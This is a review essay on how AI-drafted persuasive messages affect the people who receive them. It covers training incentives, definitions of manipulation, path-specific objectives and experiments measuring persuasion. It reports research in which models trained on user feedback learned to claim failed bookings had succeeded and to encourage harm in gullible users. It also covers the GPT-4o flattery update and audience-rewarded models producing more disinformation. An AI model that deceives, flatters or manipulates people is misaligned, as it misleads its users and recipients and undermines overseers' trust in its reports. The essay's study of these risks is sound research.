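# Protecting third parties targeted by AI-drafted persuasive messages

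## The user, the assistant and the person who receives the message

People use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to write messages to others, often to change the reader's mind. A campaign volunteer might ask for an email to undecided voters, or a tenant for a letter to a housing official. Research on manipulation by AI has mostly concerned the person who types the request. The message can also change the recipient's beliefs, but the training objectives researchers have proposed against manipulation usually leave the recipient out.

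A user might ask an assistant to draft a letter persuading a neighbour to sign a petition for the council to close their street to through traffic. The user changes a line or two of the draft and puts it through the neighbour's door. The neighbour is the recipient, the third party the message is meant to persuade. In other cases the recipient is a whole audience. In *AI-Mediated Communication* (2020), Hancock, Naaman and Levy named this kind of exchange, in which a computational agent modifies, augments or generates messages on a communicator's behalf. They likened the sender to a principal who delegates some authority to an agent. Most of the tools they surveyed worked for senders, and commonly nobody told the recipient that AI had taken part.

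The user wants a neighbour to sign a petition, and knows the street, the reasons for the petition and something about the neighbour. If the draft is too pushy or too weak, the user can say so, ask for another or give it a thumbs-down. The assistant has broad general knowledge, but it knows only what the user typed about this neighbour. *TrustMI* (2026) treats such requests as a separate class, in which someone other than the user bears the consequences and the assistant knows that person only through what the user has told it. One of its examples is a complaint to a landlord about a neighbour. The assistant can ask a question, write something milder or decline, within the rules its developer has set.

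The neighbour may know things that the user and the assistant don't, for instance that a disabled parent visits by car every day. The neighbour presumably wants to make up their own mind, but sees only the finished letter, not the request or the discarded drafts. They can argue with the user, refuse to sign or throw the letter away, but they give the assistant no instructions or feedback.

That silence is partly a result of how assistants are designed. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants that serve one user but come to involve other people. They note that standard chat formats have a single "user" role for human input, and that preference training commonly reduces feedback to one aggregate score. Recipients and others who dealt with a user through an assistant's messages or actions made up 41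 of the 123 roles they coded. Yet their five categories of risk are confusion over who is speaking, leaks of private information, failures of group coordination, breakdowns of authority and social disruption, with no separate category for influence on what a recipient believes. One safeguard they report protects the user from the recipient by keeping the assistant loyal to the user when the recipient applies pressure.

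### How training on ratings can reward influence

Developers first train a language model to predict text and then to imitate good answers. The next stage is reinforcement learning, which OpenAI describes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes responses like the higher-rated ones more likely. Many developers get such a signal from a reward model, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as a second model that learns from human preferences to score the quality of new text with a single number. The system's objective is the quantity that training maximises.

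A rating records how somebody reacted to an answer, and while a better answer will usually improve that reaction, so may flattery or a false belief about the answer's quality. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that a system trained to increase its reward has an incentive to influence the source of that reward by any available means. They trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals from simulated users. When a booking tool failed and the user could not see the failure, the model learned to report that the booking had gone through. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in gullible users while treating the others normally, even when only 2% of users were gullible. The researchers built the simulated users to be pleased by some bad answers,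 so the experiment shows how such feedback affects a model but not how common it is.

A milder version has happened in a real product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. The company began withdrawing it on 28 April. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift.

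In both cases the rating came from the person whom the model influenced. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) based the reward on the audience's response instead, so their experiment is a closer parallel to persuasive writing aimed at a third party. Two small open models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated readers, each with a different persona, chose between two versions, and the researchers trained the models on the version that the majority preferred. Approval generally rose, but the rate of misrepresentation, disinformation, populist rhetoric or encouragement of harmful behaviour also rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and fault.

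The paper's headline percentages are relative, so the absolute figures matter. Disinformation rose from 5.7% to about 7% of one model's campaign statements and from 1.7% to as much as 4.8% of its social media posts, the largest relative increase, but it fell in the other model's posts. The readers were simulated, though in a follow-up with real people the trained model's product descriptions won 520 of 925 comparisons against the untrained model's. It seems safe to conclude that rewarding a model for an audience's approval can lead it to gain some extra approval through some extra falsehood, even if nobody asked for the falsehood.

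### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

A letter that changes a neighbour's mind does not necessarily wrong the neighbour. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses "persuasion" for any influence meant to change a person's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion is open about its goal, offers relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and leaves the person able to weigh them. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Deception is the special case of deliberately causing a false belief.

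Citing the council's own traffic count in the letter is rational persuasion, while inventing an accident is deception. Writing that "everyone else on the street has signed, and people will notice who hasn't" is arguably manipulation, even if it is true.

Definitions of deception tend to depend on what the deceiver believes. Under the definition in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023), which does not consider who gains, one agent deceives another about a proposition if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other holds a false belief about the proposition, and the deceiver does not share that belief.

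Manipulation is harder to define. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found that notions of it vary along four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. An incentive exists if influencing people raises the reward that the system receives in training. An incentive is not enough for manipulation, since the system may never learn to act on it, and it is not strictly necessary, since a system could manipulate someone by chance. A system has intent, in the paper's sense, if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. There is no agreed way to measure intent, but a definition without it would count accidents as manipulation.

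Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. On this account, a person who is aware of the influence is persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they do not. It is unclear what the person must be unaware of for the influence to count as covert. A neighbour who receives a letter asking for a signature knows what the letter is for, but may have no idea that software chose its arguments. Judging whether the influence caused harm requires a comparison, and the person's earlier beliefs are a poor baseline because people change their minds anyway, often for the better.

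Carroll and colleagues explicitly set aside people who use AI to manipulate others and focus on systems that manipulate without any human intending it. The neighbour's letter fits neither description well. The user intended to persuade, but may not have intended the line about who will notice, which the assistant could have added on its own.

A definition written for language models in particular comes from Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*. A language agent's communication is manipulative, they propose, if two conditions hold:

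1. The human registers something from the agent.
2. The human responds in a way that (a) benefits the agent and (b) results from any of three causes: the human's rational deliberation has been bypassed, the human has adopted a faulty mental state, or the human is under pressure, facing a cost from the agent for not doing as it says.

Manipulation does not require the agent to intend anything. The candidate tactics include guilt-tripping, peer pressure and playing on fears, all of which could easily appear in a letter about a petition. Condition 2(a) serves a practical purpose. "Benefit" can mean a higher score on the agent's objective, which its designers can inspect, so the condition covers manipulation that the objective systematically encourages and excludes mere error. This works well for a chatbot whose objective is to get a thumbs-up from its user.

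It works badly for the letter, because the benefit goes to the user. Suppose the user likes the draft, gives it a thumbs-up and delivers it the next morning, and the neighbour feels guilty and signs. The signature doesn't change the assistant's reward, so condition 2(a) fails and the letter does not count as manipulative, however much it relied on guilt. If the user instead waits for the signature before giving the thumbs-up, the same letter, with the same effect on the neighbour, meets the condition.

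The definition can be partly defended by reading "benefit" more broadly. Users approve drafts that look likely to work, and some of them judge this well, so over many requests training favours letters that do work. But the reward still depends on what the user expects, while the condition concerns how the human actually responds. The clause on pressure has a similar problem, because the disapproval the neighbour faces comes from other people on the street, not from the agent.

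One could amend the definition to cover benefits to the agent or to the person it writes for. But then nobody could establish the benefit from the objective alone, because they would also have to know what the user wanted.

The definition in Akbulut and colleagues has no such clause. It depends on what happens to the target's reasoning, so it applies more readily to a recipient, although it doesn't specify whether the user or the assistant must be the one acting "deliberately". They also separate harm in the process, which is present whenever someone tries to subvert another person's judgment, from harm in the outcome, which depends on whether the attempt succeeds and leaves the person worse off. On this view, a guilt-tripping letter involves harm in the process even if the neighbour throws it away. In their experiments, with 10,101 participants, how often the model used manipulative cues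 did not consistently predict how successful it was, so there is good reason to measure the two separately.

### Reading incentives off a diagram

The two versions of the thumbs-up differ in what causes what. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to work out an agent's incentives from this kind of difference. It uses causal influence diagrams, which are graphs with three types of node: the agent's decisions, its rewards (called "utilities" in the paper), and everything else that matters in the situation. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent can observe when it decides. Any other arrow means that the first node directly affects the second. The arrows never form a loop. In the paper's example, a system chooses which posts to show, the posts affect the user's opinions, and posts and opinions together affect the clicks that earn the system its reward.

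For the letter, two chains of arrows are enough:

- letter → neighbour's belief → signature → user's rating
- letter → user's opinion of the letter → user's rating

The letter is the decision and the rating is the reward. "Neighbour's belief" and "user's opinion of the letter" are belief nodes, which represent what each person thinks.

A control incentive over some variable X is a reason to influence X because doing so changes the reward. (The paper's term is "instrumental control incentive".) Write U for the total reward, and U(X_d) for the reward the agent would get if X took the value it would have had under some decision d, while the agent's actual decision still had all its other effects. There is a control incentive over X if, for every optimal policy,

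E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U],

where both expectations are conditional on what the agent observes. In words, if the agent could choose its influence on X separately from everything else it does, the choice would matter to its reward.

Checking this directly would take a full numerical model, but Everitt and colleagues proved that, for diagrams with a single decision, the graph alone is enough to determine whether such an incentive is possible. A diagram of this kind admits a control incentive over X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision to a reward through X. When the user rates the letter after hearing from the neighbour, the first chain is such a path through the neighbour's belief. Training can then favour letters for their effect on that belief. When the user rates the draft before delivering it, there is no arrow from signature to rating. The letter still changes the neighbour's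 belief, but no path leads from that belief to the reward, so there is no control incentive over it.

The absence of a control incentive therefore gives the neighbour little assurance. The formal definition leaves out side effects, so an optimal policy may systematically affect a variable without having a control incentive over it. Here the effect on the neighbour is what the user asked for, and the user's approval of a persuasive draft is enough to produce it.

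The path test can show that an incentive is possible but not how strong it is, and its result depends on drawing the diagram's arrows correctly. Drawing them correctly may be hard when the system is a language model. In 2023, Carroll and colleagues knew of no work that had applied these diagrams to such models.

The second chain is present in both versions, so the assistant may have an incentive to influence the user's opinion regardless of when the rating comes. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) proposed removing such incentives with a path-specific objective, which counts only the effects of an action that do not pass through the part of the world the designers want to protect.

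## How an objective that protects only the user's beliefs works

Farquhar and colleagues propose a path-specific objective to stop an assistant from manipulating its user. The system gains nothing in training by changing the user's beliefs, and nobody has to score those beliefs. Penalising harmful changes instead would require a developer to specify which changes are harmful, and with political opinions it may be wrong even to try.

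### Dividing the state

The method starts from a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions in which the system repeatedly takes an action, the state of the world changes and the system receives a reward. Farquhar and colleagues divide the state into a robust part, S, which the system may influence freely, and a delicate part, Z, which it should not use as a means to an end. For a system that recommends articles, S might include how often people visit and Z what they like to read. The system may then get people to visit more often by serving them well, but it should not make their tastes more predictable in order to increase its reward.

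A part of the state is delicate if a reward for it is hard to write and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. The reward may be hard to write because no ranking of the outcomes is defensible, or because the designers have a ranking but can't state it precisely. Sometimes they can state it but not enforce it, as when the system can alter the mechanism that computes its reward. The law may also forbid the reward. For example, a trading system that profits by moving a price may be manipulating the market. Designers may also want to keep roles separate, much as judges apply the law without regard to politics.

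Leaving Z out of the reward is not enough if Z, like opinions that affect clicks, influences something the reward does count.

### Scoring an action

To compute a path-specific objective, the designers:

1. divide the state into S and Z;
2. choose a default, which is the action or course of events to compare against;
3. estimate how Z would evolve under the default;
4. score each possible action by the reward it would earn if Z followed that course regardless, while everything else responded to the action as usual.

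As a formula, the score of an action a is

score(a) = E[U(a, π, Z_ā, ε)].

The symbols mean the following:

- U is the total reward.
- a is the action under consideration.
- ā ("a-bar") is the default action.
- π is the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that the designers assume the system will follow at later steps.
- Z_ā is the course that the delicate state would take after the default action.
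- ε stands for everything left to chance, and E is the average over it.

Ordinary training uses E[U(a, π, Z_a, ε)], where Z_a is the course that the delicate state takes after the action itself. The two objectives differ only in that subscript. (Strictly, the path-specific objective also subtracts the reward of the default action. That amount is the same for every a, so it doesn't affect which action scores best.)

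In a causal influence diagram, step 4 means deleting every arrow into Z from the system's actions or from the robust state. No path then leads from the action through Z to the reward, so the system has no control incentive over Z. The arrows out of Z remain, so the system can still respond to what a user believes, for instance by giving a beginner a simpler explanation.

Under this objective, the system gets no reward from changes in the user's beliefs (Z). It is not required to keep Z constant or avoid affecting it, so those beliefs may still change a great deal during a conversation.

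### Setting the default course

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate the default course. The most principled is to pick a trustworthy policy and simulate how Z would change if that policy chose the actions, but this requires a good simulation of the whole system. If designers don't have one but know how Z tends to change by itself, they can write a rule for that change. If they can't do that either, they can hold Z at its present value, which is reasonable if they expect it to change little.

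In all three cases, Z's default course must not depend, even indirectly, on the action under consideration, or the incentive returns. If designers use the course Z takes under the system's own policy as the default, the result is ordinary training.

The choice of default also involves a value judgment. Carroll and colleagues point out that people's opinions might drift towards polarisation on their own, and it is unclear what having no recommendation system would mean. It could mean random posts, posts in date order, a competitor's system or no platform at all. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adds that evaluating a system by the preferences people would have had without it means giving up on helping them improve those preferences. This seems a real drawback for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, whose purpose is to change people.

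### The barging example

In the smallest example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. It can take a long path or a short one. A person is standing on the short path, and the person's position is the delicate state.

| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | 1 point, and the episode ends | 1 point, and the episode ends |
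| Take the short way | Nothing happens | 10 points, and the episode ends |
| Barge | The person falls into the river; 0 points | Nothing happens |

Ordinary training produces an agent that pushes the person into the river and then takes the short way, for 10 points. Now suppose the designers score every plan as if the person will stay where they are now. If the person is on the path, pushing them no longer counts as clearing the short way, so the short way is worth 0 points and the best choice is the long way, for 1 point.

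In a case this simple, the designers could penalize the agent for barging. With a penalty of 11 points, barging and taking the short way would score −1, so the long way would again be best. The path-specific agent takes the long way without anyone specifying a penalty, which is useful when nobody knows how to specify one, as with beliefs.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested an agent that takes a random action 10% of the time and sometimes knocks the person into the river by accident. At the next step, the designers hold the person's position at its new value, the short way is worth 10 points, and the agent takes it. The agent averages 1.43 points, or 0.9 after the fine. The researchers consider this flexibility desirable in many cases, because the agent adapts to a change it had no incentive to cause. It is less clearly desirable with beliefs, because if an assistant accidentally leaves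 a user with a false belief, this version of the objective does not stop it from profiting from that belief later.

### What the method cannot guarantee

Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically while others try to influence them in many directions, but they acknowledge that stability is hard to prove.

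Their second experiment shows what happens without it. In a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, recommendation systems earned a point for each click. Users who clicked became more likely to return, and all users became more interested in whatever they saw. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as robust. All three defaults slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and they added less than 15% to training time. The trusted-policy default, which here meant recommending at random, did slightly better than the other two.

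But preferences still drifted. Even a system that recommended at random caused some drift, and accurate recommendations caused more because they showed people the same topics more often. Outside the simulation, the articles a user finds most interesting might also radicalise them, so a system with no incentive to radicalise anyone could do so just by recommending accurately.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe a similar failure in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it would not make him happy, and he would never pursue it on his own. An assistant serves the preferences he would have had without it, so it encourages him to write, and he becomes a poet who dislikes being one. The assistant is still scored on those same preferences, even though his actual preferences have changed.

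Experiments also cannot identify the effect that the objective is supposed to count beyond a single step. Suppose today's recommendation makes a user more loyal. Loyalty leads to more clicks tomorrow, which the objective counts. It also leads the user to see more articles, which changes their preferences, and the objective leaves out any clicks gained that way. To measure only the first effect, an experimenter would have to give the same user two levels of loyalty at once, a raised one for the clicks and the default one for the preferences. This is impossible with real people, though a simulation can do it under certain assumptions. Designers would also have to draw the right diagram and at least partly observe what people believe, which is difficult.

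Somebody must also decide what counts as delicate. Farquhar and colleagues call this a complicated ethical decision, and the method does not help make it. If the designers of a writing assistant list only the user's beliefs as delicate, the objective treats everyone else's beliefs as robust.

### The petition letter under such an objective

The following example is invented, including its numbers. A user asks an assistant for a letter persuading a neighbour to sign the petition and delivers whatever draft comes back. The reward arrives after the neighbour has decided, and it has three parts:

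reward = 2 for the quality of the draft + 10 × the chance that the neighbour signs + 1 if a flattering note inflates the user's opinion of the draft.

A separate check awards the 2 points for quality, and every draft earns them. If there is a flattering note, the assistant attaches it to the draft for the user to read, and the neighbour never sees the note.

There are three possible drafts. An ineffective one only mentions the petition, and the neighbour signs with probability 0.10. The honest draft, H, gives the council's traffic count and the reasons for closing the street, which raises the probability to 0.30. The pressuring draft, M, warns that people on the street will notice who hasn't signed, and the probability is 0.45.

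| Draft | Chance of signing | Ordinary objective, no note | Ordinary objective, with note | Objective protecting the user's opinion, with or without note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffective | 0.10 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| H (honest) | 0.30 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| M (pressuring) | 0.45 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 |

Ordinary training favours M with the flattering note, which scores 2 + 4.5 + 1 = 7.5 points. If the developer makes the user's opinion of the draft the delicate state, with "no note" as the default, the score uses the opinion the user would have had without flattery. Flattery then no longer earns the extra point, so the assistant has no reason either to flatter the user or to avoid it.

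The neighbour is no better off. M still scores higher than H, 6.5 to 5.0, the same 1.5-point margin as before. The letter still affects the neighbour's belief, which affects the signature and therefore the reward, so the assistant still has a control incentive over that belief. The developer could truthfully say that the objective gives the assistant no incentive to manipulate its user, but the assistant would still learn to pressure the neighbour.

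This result does not depend on the exact weights. If the drafts are equally well written and the objective gives a signature any positive weight, it will choose the draft most likely to get one. The result does depend on the assumption that pressure works better than reasons. If H were the more persuasive draft, the same objective would choose it for its effectiveness rather than its honesty.

The timing of the reward also matters. If the whole reward were instead the user's rating on first reading the draft, the draft could affect the reward only through the user's opinion. Holding that opinion at its default would then remove the reward for good writing along with the reward for flattery. A developer who wants to protect the user's opinion therefore needs part of the reward to depend on something else. For a persuasive letter, an obvious candidate is whether the letter worked, but rewarding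 that creates the incentive to influence the neighbour's belief. Protecting the user could therefore, in practice, push a developer towards an objective that is worse for recipients.

The formula allows Z to include the neighbour's belief as well as the user's, and the effects of including it depend heavily on the default.

### Whose beliefs the research has covered

Most of this literature studies systems that can influence only one person. In the recommendation examples, the person whose preferences might change is also the person whose clicks supply the reward. The 2024 framework from Carroll and colleagues models one person's changing preferences, and all eight objectives they compare weigh that person's past, present, future or hypothetical preferences. They expect the framework could extend to society as a whole, but they don't work this out.

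Measurements of manipulation also focus on the user. Akbulut and colleagues compared participants who talked to a model with participants who read static cards, and recorded whether each person's initial view grew stronger or flipped. Their participants were in the user's position, whereas the recipient of an AI-drafted message reads a finished text and can't question the model that wrote it.

Carroll and colleagues explicitly excluded people who use AI to manipulate others from their 2023 paper, because AI systems increasingly show capabilities their designers did not foresee and because earlier research had already studied intentional manipulation extensively. These are fair reasons for limiting one paper, but work on either disinformation campaigns or unintended manipulation of users could easily leave out a case like the petition letter.

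Little later work applies path-specific objectives to language models, and no published experiment appears to have trained a language model to gain nothing from changing a user's beliefs, let alone a recipient's. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* trained agents with such an objective, but only in two one-step toy games, and it notes that the method also stops an agent from persuading or teaching. Williams and colleagues, whose models learned to manipulate simulated users, cite the approach but don't test it, and they doubt that it or related methods would be enough without unrealistic assumptions.

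The closest work on language models is *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). Its method trains a system on the immediate reward for each step plus an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be, and ignores what actually happens later. *MONA* uses causal influence diagrams to prove that such a system has no control incentive over later states and rewards, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning creates one. The system still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval, and *MONA* states that the method cannot stop a chatbot from telling users what they want to hear. In the petition example, an overseer would judge the letter before the neighbour read it. That would remove the control incentive over the neighbour's belief, but an overseer who approved of letters that looked likely to work might still prefer M.

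Two other projects use part of the idea. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) reports a significant drop in deception after training models with a measure of "belief misalignment" in the listener. This makes the listener's beliefs part of the reward, which a path-specific objective avoids. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) has a language-model agent draw a causal influence diagram of its task, consult it before acting and revise it as the task proceeds. So the diagrams have come into use with language models since 2023, but here they guide the agent's reasoning during the task and don't change its training objective.

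## How much one AI-written message changes a reader's mind

In the petition example, the right letter could raise the chance of a signature from 0.10 to 0.45. Researchers have found smaller effects when testing AI-written messages on real readers, although they usually measure opinions rather than signatures. A single message of about 200 words tends to move readers 2 to 10 points on a 100-point scale, about as far as one by a competent human writer. Live conversations move people further, and recent models have been more persuasive than expert human persuaders in text conversations.

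### How the experiments work

In most of these experiments, researchers pick a policy, such as a public smoking ban, and recruit a large group of people online. They randomly assign each person to read a message written by a model, a message written by a human, or an unrelated control text. Everyone then rates their support for the policy from 0 to 100. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in everything except what they read, so the text is the likely cause of any sizeable difference in their support.

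If the control group averages 50 and the people who read the AI's message average 54, the effect is 4 percentage points. Every reader could have moved a little, or one in ten could have moved 40 points while the rest stayed where they were, so the effect does not mean that 4% of readers changed sides. A petition needs a yes or a no, so a 4-point shift changes the decision only of people who were already close to signing.

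Many researchers also ask for people's views beforehand, which makes the estimate more precise. A few leave out the control group and report only the change between the two answers. That figure is less trustworthy because some people will shift their second answer toward what they think the researchers expect.

### Single messages

The first studies used GPT-3, an OpenAI model that is now outdated. *Working With AI to Persuade* (Karinshak et al., 2023) compared GPT-3's messages in favour of COVID-19 vaccination with messages from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In two comparisons, with 802 and 443 participants, readers rated GPT-3's messages as more effective. But people can rate a message highly without changing their minds.

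Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, measured how much AI-written messages changed readers' minds. They ran three experiments with 4,829 Americans in late 2022, using GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The control group read neutral texts on subjects like the history of skiing. The AI's messages raised support for a smoking ban by 3.6 points and for an assault weapons ban by 1.8 points. Messages written by ordinary people raised support by 3.4 and 2.4 points, and the difference between AI and human messages was not statistically significant for either policy. The third experiment, on four other policies, found an effect of 3.2 points.

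In the first two experiments, one group read a message that an earlier participant had picked from five AI drafts, much as a user might ask for several versions of a letter and send the best. The chosen messages moved readers by 5.0 points in the first experiment and 2.4 in the second. Across both experiments combined, they moved readers 0.9 points more than unselected AI messages did, a difference just short of statistical significance. Choosing among drafts may help, but probably not by much.

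*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) found far larger effects. The researchers took six articles from covert campaigns that probably had Iranian or Russian state backing, and had GPT-3 write articles making the same points. In December 2021 they showed some of these to 8,221 US adults. Without reading an article, 24.4% of respondents agreed with its main claim, compared with 43.5% after reading GPT-3's version and 47.4% after reading the original.

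These figures measure how many people agree, so they can't be compared with points on an opinion scale. The claims were also different in kind. One was that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall, and most readers probably had no firm view on that before reading about it in an article. It seems much easier to get people to believe an unfamiliar claim than to shift their opinion on gun control.

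Human help made the AI-written propaganda more persuasive. When the researchers dropped the two AI articles out of 18 that failed to make the intended claim, agreement rose to 45.6%. When they also improved the prompts and counted only the best of three articles on each topic, it reached 52.7%, higher than for the original propaganda. That last figure somewhat overstates what a propagandist could achieve, because the researchers chose the best articles using survey results that a propagandist would not have in advance.

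In 2024 Anthropic published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, in which Durmus and colleagues tested three generations of its Claude models. The 3,832 participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words and rated it again. The 56 claims covered subjects on which few people have settled views, such as rules for AI companions. Most participants moved by one point or not at all. Newer models were more persuasive than older ones of the same class, and the strongest, Claude 3 Opus, did not differ significantly from the human writers. Of the four prompts tested, the one that allowed the model to make up facts and sources produced the most persuasive arguments overall.

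Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, from one with 70 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. In spring 2024, they assigned 25,982 US adults to read either one message on one of ten policies or no message. A model of average size moved readers by 5.8 points. Persuasiveness rose with model size but levelled off early, and models with 7 to 13 billion parameters were about as persuasive as the largest. No model was significantly more persuasive than a set of human-written messages that had worked in earlier research.

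The likely reason is that small models sometimes wandered off topic or argued for the wrong side. Once Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for whether a message was legible, on topic and on the right side, size no longer predicted persuasion, and the largest models already had full marks on all three. By their best-fitting curve, a model a hundred times larger than the largest size they assumed would gain only about 1.25 points. But they did not train any model to persuade, and they measured opinions only once, so the study doesn't establish an upper limit on persuasion or show how long the effect lasts.

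### Why the findings vary

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 estimates from seven studies that directly compared AI with human persuaders, including those by Karinshak, Bai and Goldstein. The studies had 17,422 participants in total. To compare results measured on different scales, the meta-analysis uses Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers, with a small correction for sample size. The pooled result was g = 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If answers on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25, AI's advantage would be half a point.

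This figure is the difference in persuasiveness between AI and human persuaders, so a value near zero means the two were about equally persuasive, and both may still have changed people's minds.

About 76% of the variation among the 12 estimates behind this average was beyond what chance would explain. Part of the reason must be that one study compared AI with a crowd worker, another with a public health agency and a third with a state propagandist. The outcomes ranged from ratings of a message to whether people followed advice in a quiz, and five estimates came from conversations rather than single texts.

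Hölbling and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the language model, the topic and the format. None made a significant difference on its own, but together they accounted for 82% of the variation between studies, with conversations much more persuasive than single messages. As the researchers warn, however, a statistical model with six coefficients can fit almost any set of 12 estimates. This one also implies that GPT-3 is more persuasive than GPT-4, so better evidence is needed to show that conversation increases persuasion.

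The single-message studies suggest that topic matters too. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) found an average shift of 9.7 points after one message by GPT-4o, several times what Bai and colleagues had found. They deliberately chose policies that few people have strong views about, such as paying college athletes. They had no control group, so some of the shift may not be due to the message. Most neighbours probably have weaker views about a street closure than about gun control, as with paying college athletes, but the neighbour whose parent visits by car probably has stronger ones.

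### One message compared with a conversation

The better evidence on conversation comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Most participants discussed a political issue with a model instructed to persuade them, averaging seven turns and nine minutes. Others read a single 200-word message by the same model.

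| Model | One message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.1 points | 9.0 points |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.9 points | 10.5 points |

The conversation therefore added about 3 to 3.5 points. An earlier, smaller study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), reported that messages designed to make people think through interaction were not clearly more persuasive than one generic message. The *Levers* result deserves more weight because the study was larger and the result appeared with two models.

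Between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. These experiments produced no comparable figure for a single message.

### What makes a model more persuasive

The main purpose of *Levers* was to find out which choices by a developer or a user make a model more persuasive. The researchers tested 19 models on 707 issues, and then checked 466,769 factual claims that the models had made. (They also varied what the model knew about each participant, which belongs with the evidence on tailoring.)

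Larger models were more persuasive, as they had been with single messages. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for a model's initial training was associated with a 1.6-point increase in persuasion. But two versions of GPT-4o, apparently the same size but with different post-training (the stages that follow text prediction), differed by 3.5 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried two kinds of post-training for persuasion. In the first, models learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, which did not significantly change how persuasive they were. In the second, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would change the participant's belief. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the largest predicted change.

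The reward model added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3 for open-source models, but only 0.6 points for commercial ones. A small Llama model with 8 billion parameters rose from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o. Anyone with modest resources could therefore build a fairly persuasive model outside the control of the companies that run the largest models.

As in El and Zou's experiment, the score depended on the audience's response, but here the reward model was trained on real people's changes of belief. The reward model only selected from finished replies and did not change the persuading model.

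Prompts mattered about as much. The researchers compared a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible with prompts built on theories of persuasion, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. The most effective prompt, an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence, produced an effect of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for the plain instruction. Moral appeals did worse than the plain instruction, as did deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's own experiences and listens without judging.

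The number of checkable claims a model makes, which the researchers call information density, seems to explain much of the difference. Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Density accounted for 44% of the variation in effects across all the conditions they tested, and 75% among models with a commercial developer's own post-training. They did not vary the number of claims on its own, so something else about fact-heavy conversations could be responsible for the added persuasion.

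The claims were not always true. Overall, the fact-checking rated 81% of them as accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate:

- Told to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other prompts.
- The reward model lowered the accuracy of the open-source models by 2.2 points.
- The newer GPT-4o, which was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older version, was 12.5 points less accurate.

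With the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training, the estimated effect was 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. In those conditions, models made 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

The false claims were not necessarily what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. After controlling for the total number of claims, they found no evidence that inaccurate ones helped. The most likely explanation is that a model pressed for more and more facts runs short of true ones. Anthropic had earlier found that a prompt that allowed the model to make things up worked best, which suggests that false claims do help, but that prompt may simply have led to more evidence of every kind.

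The cause of the falsehoods makes little practical difference to the recipient, who receives them either way, but it matters for prevention. If falsehood is only a by-product, a developer could train the model to avoid it without making its messages much less persuasive, and users who want effective letters would have less reason to object.

### AI against expert persuaders

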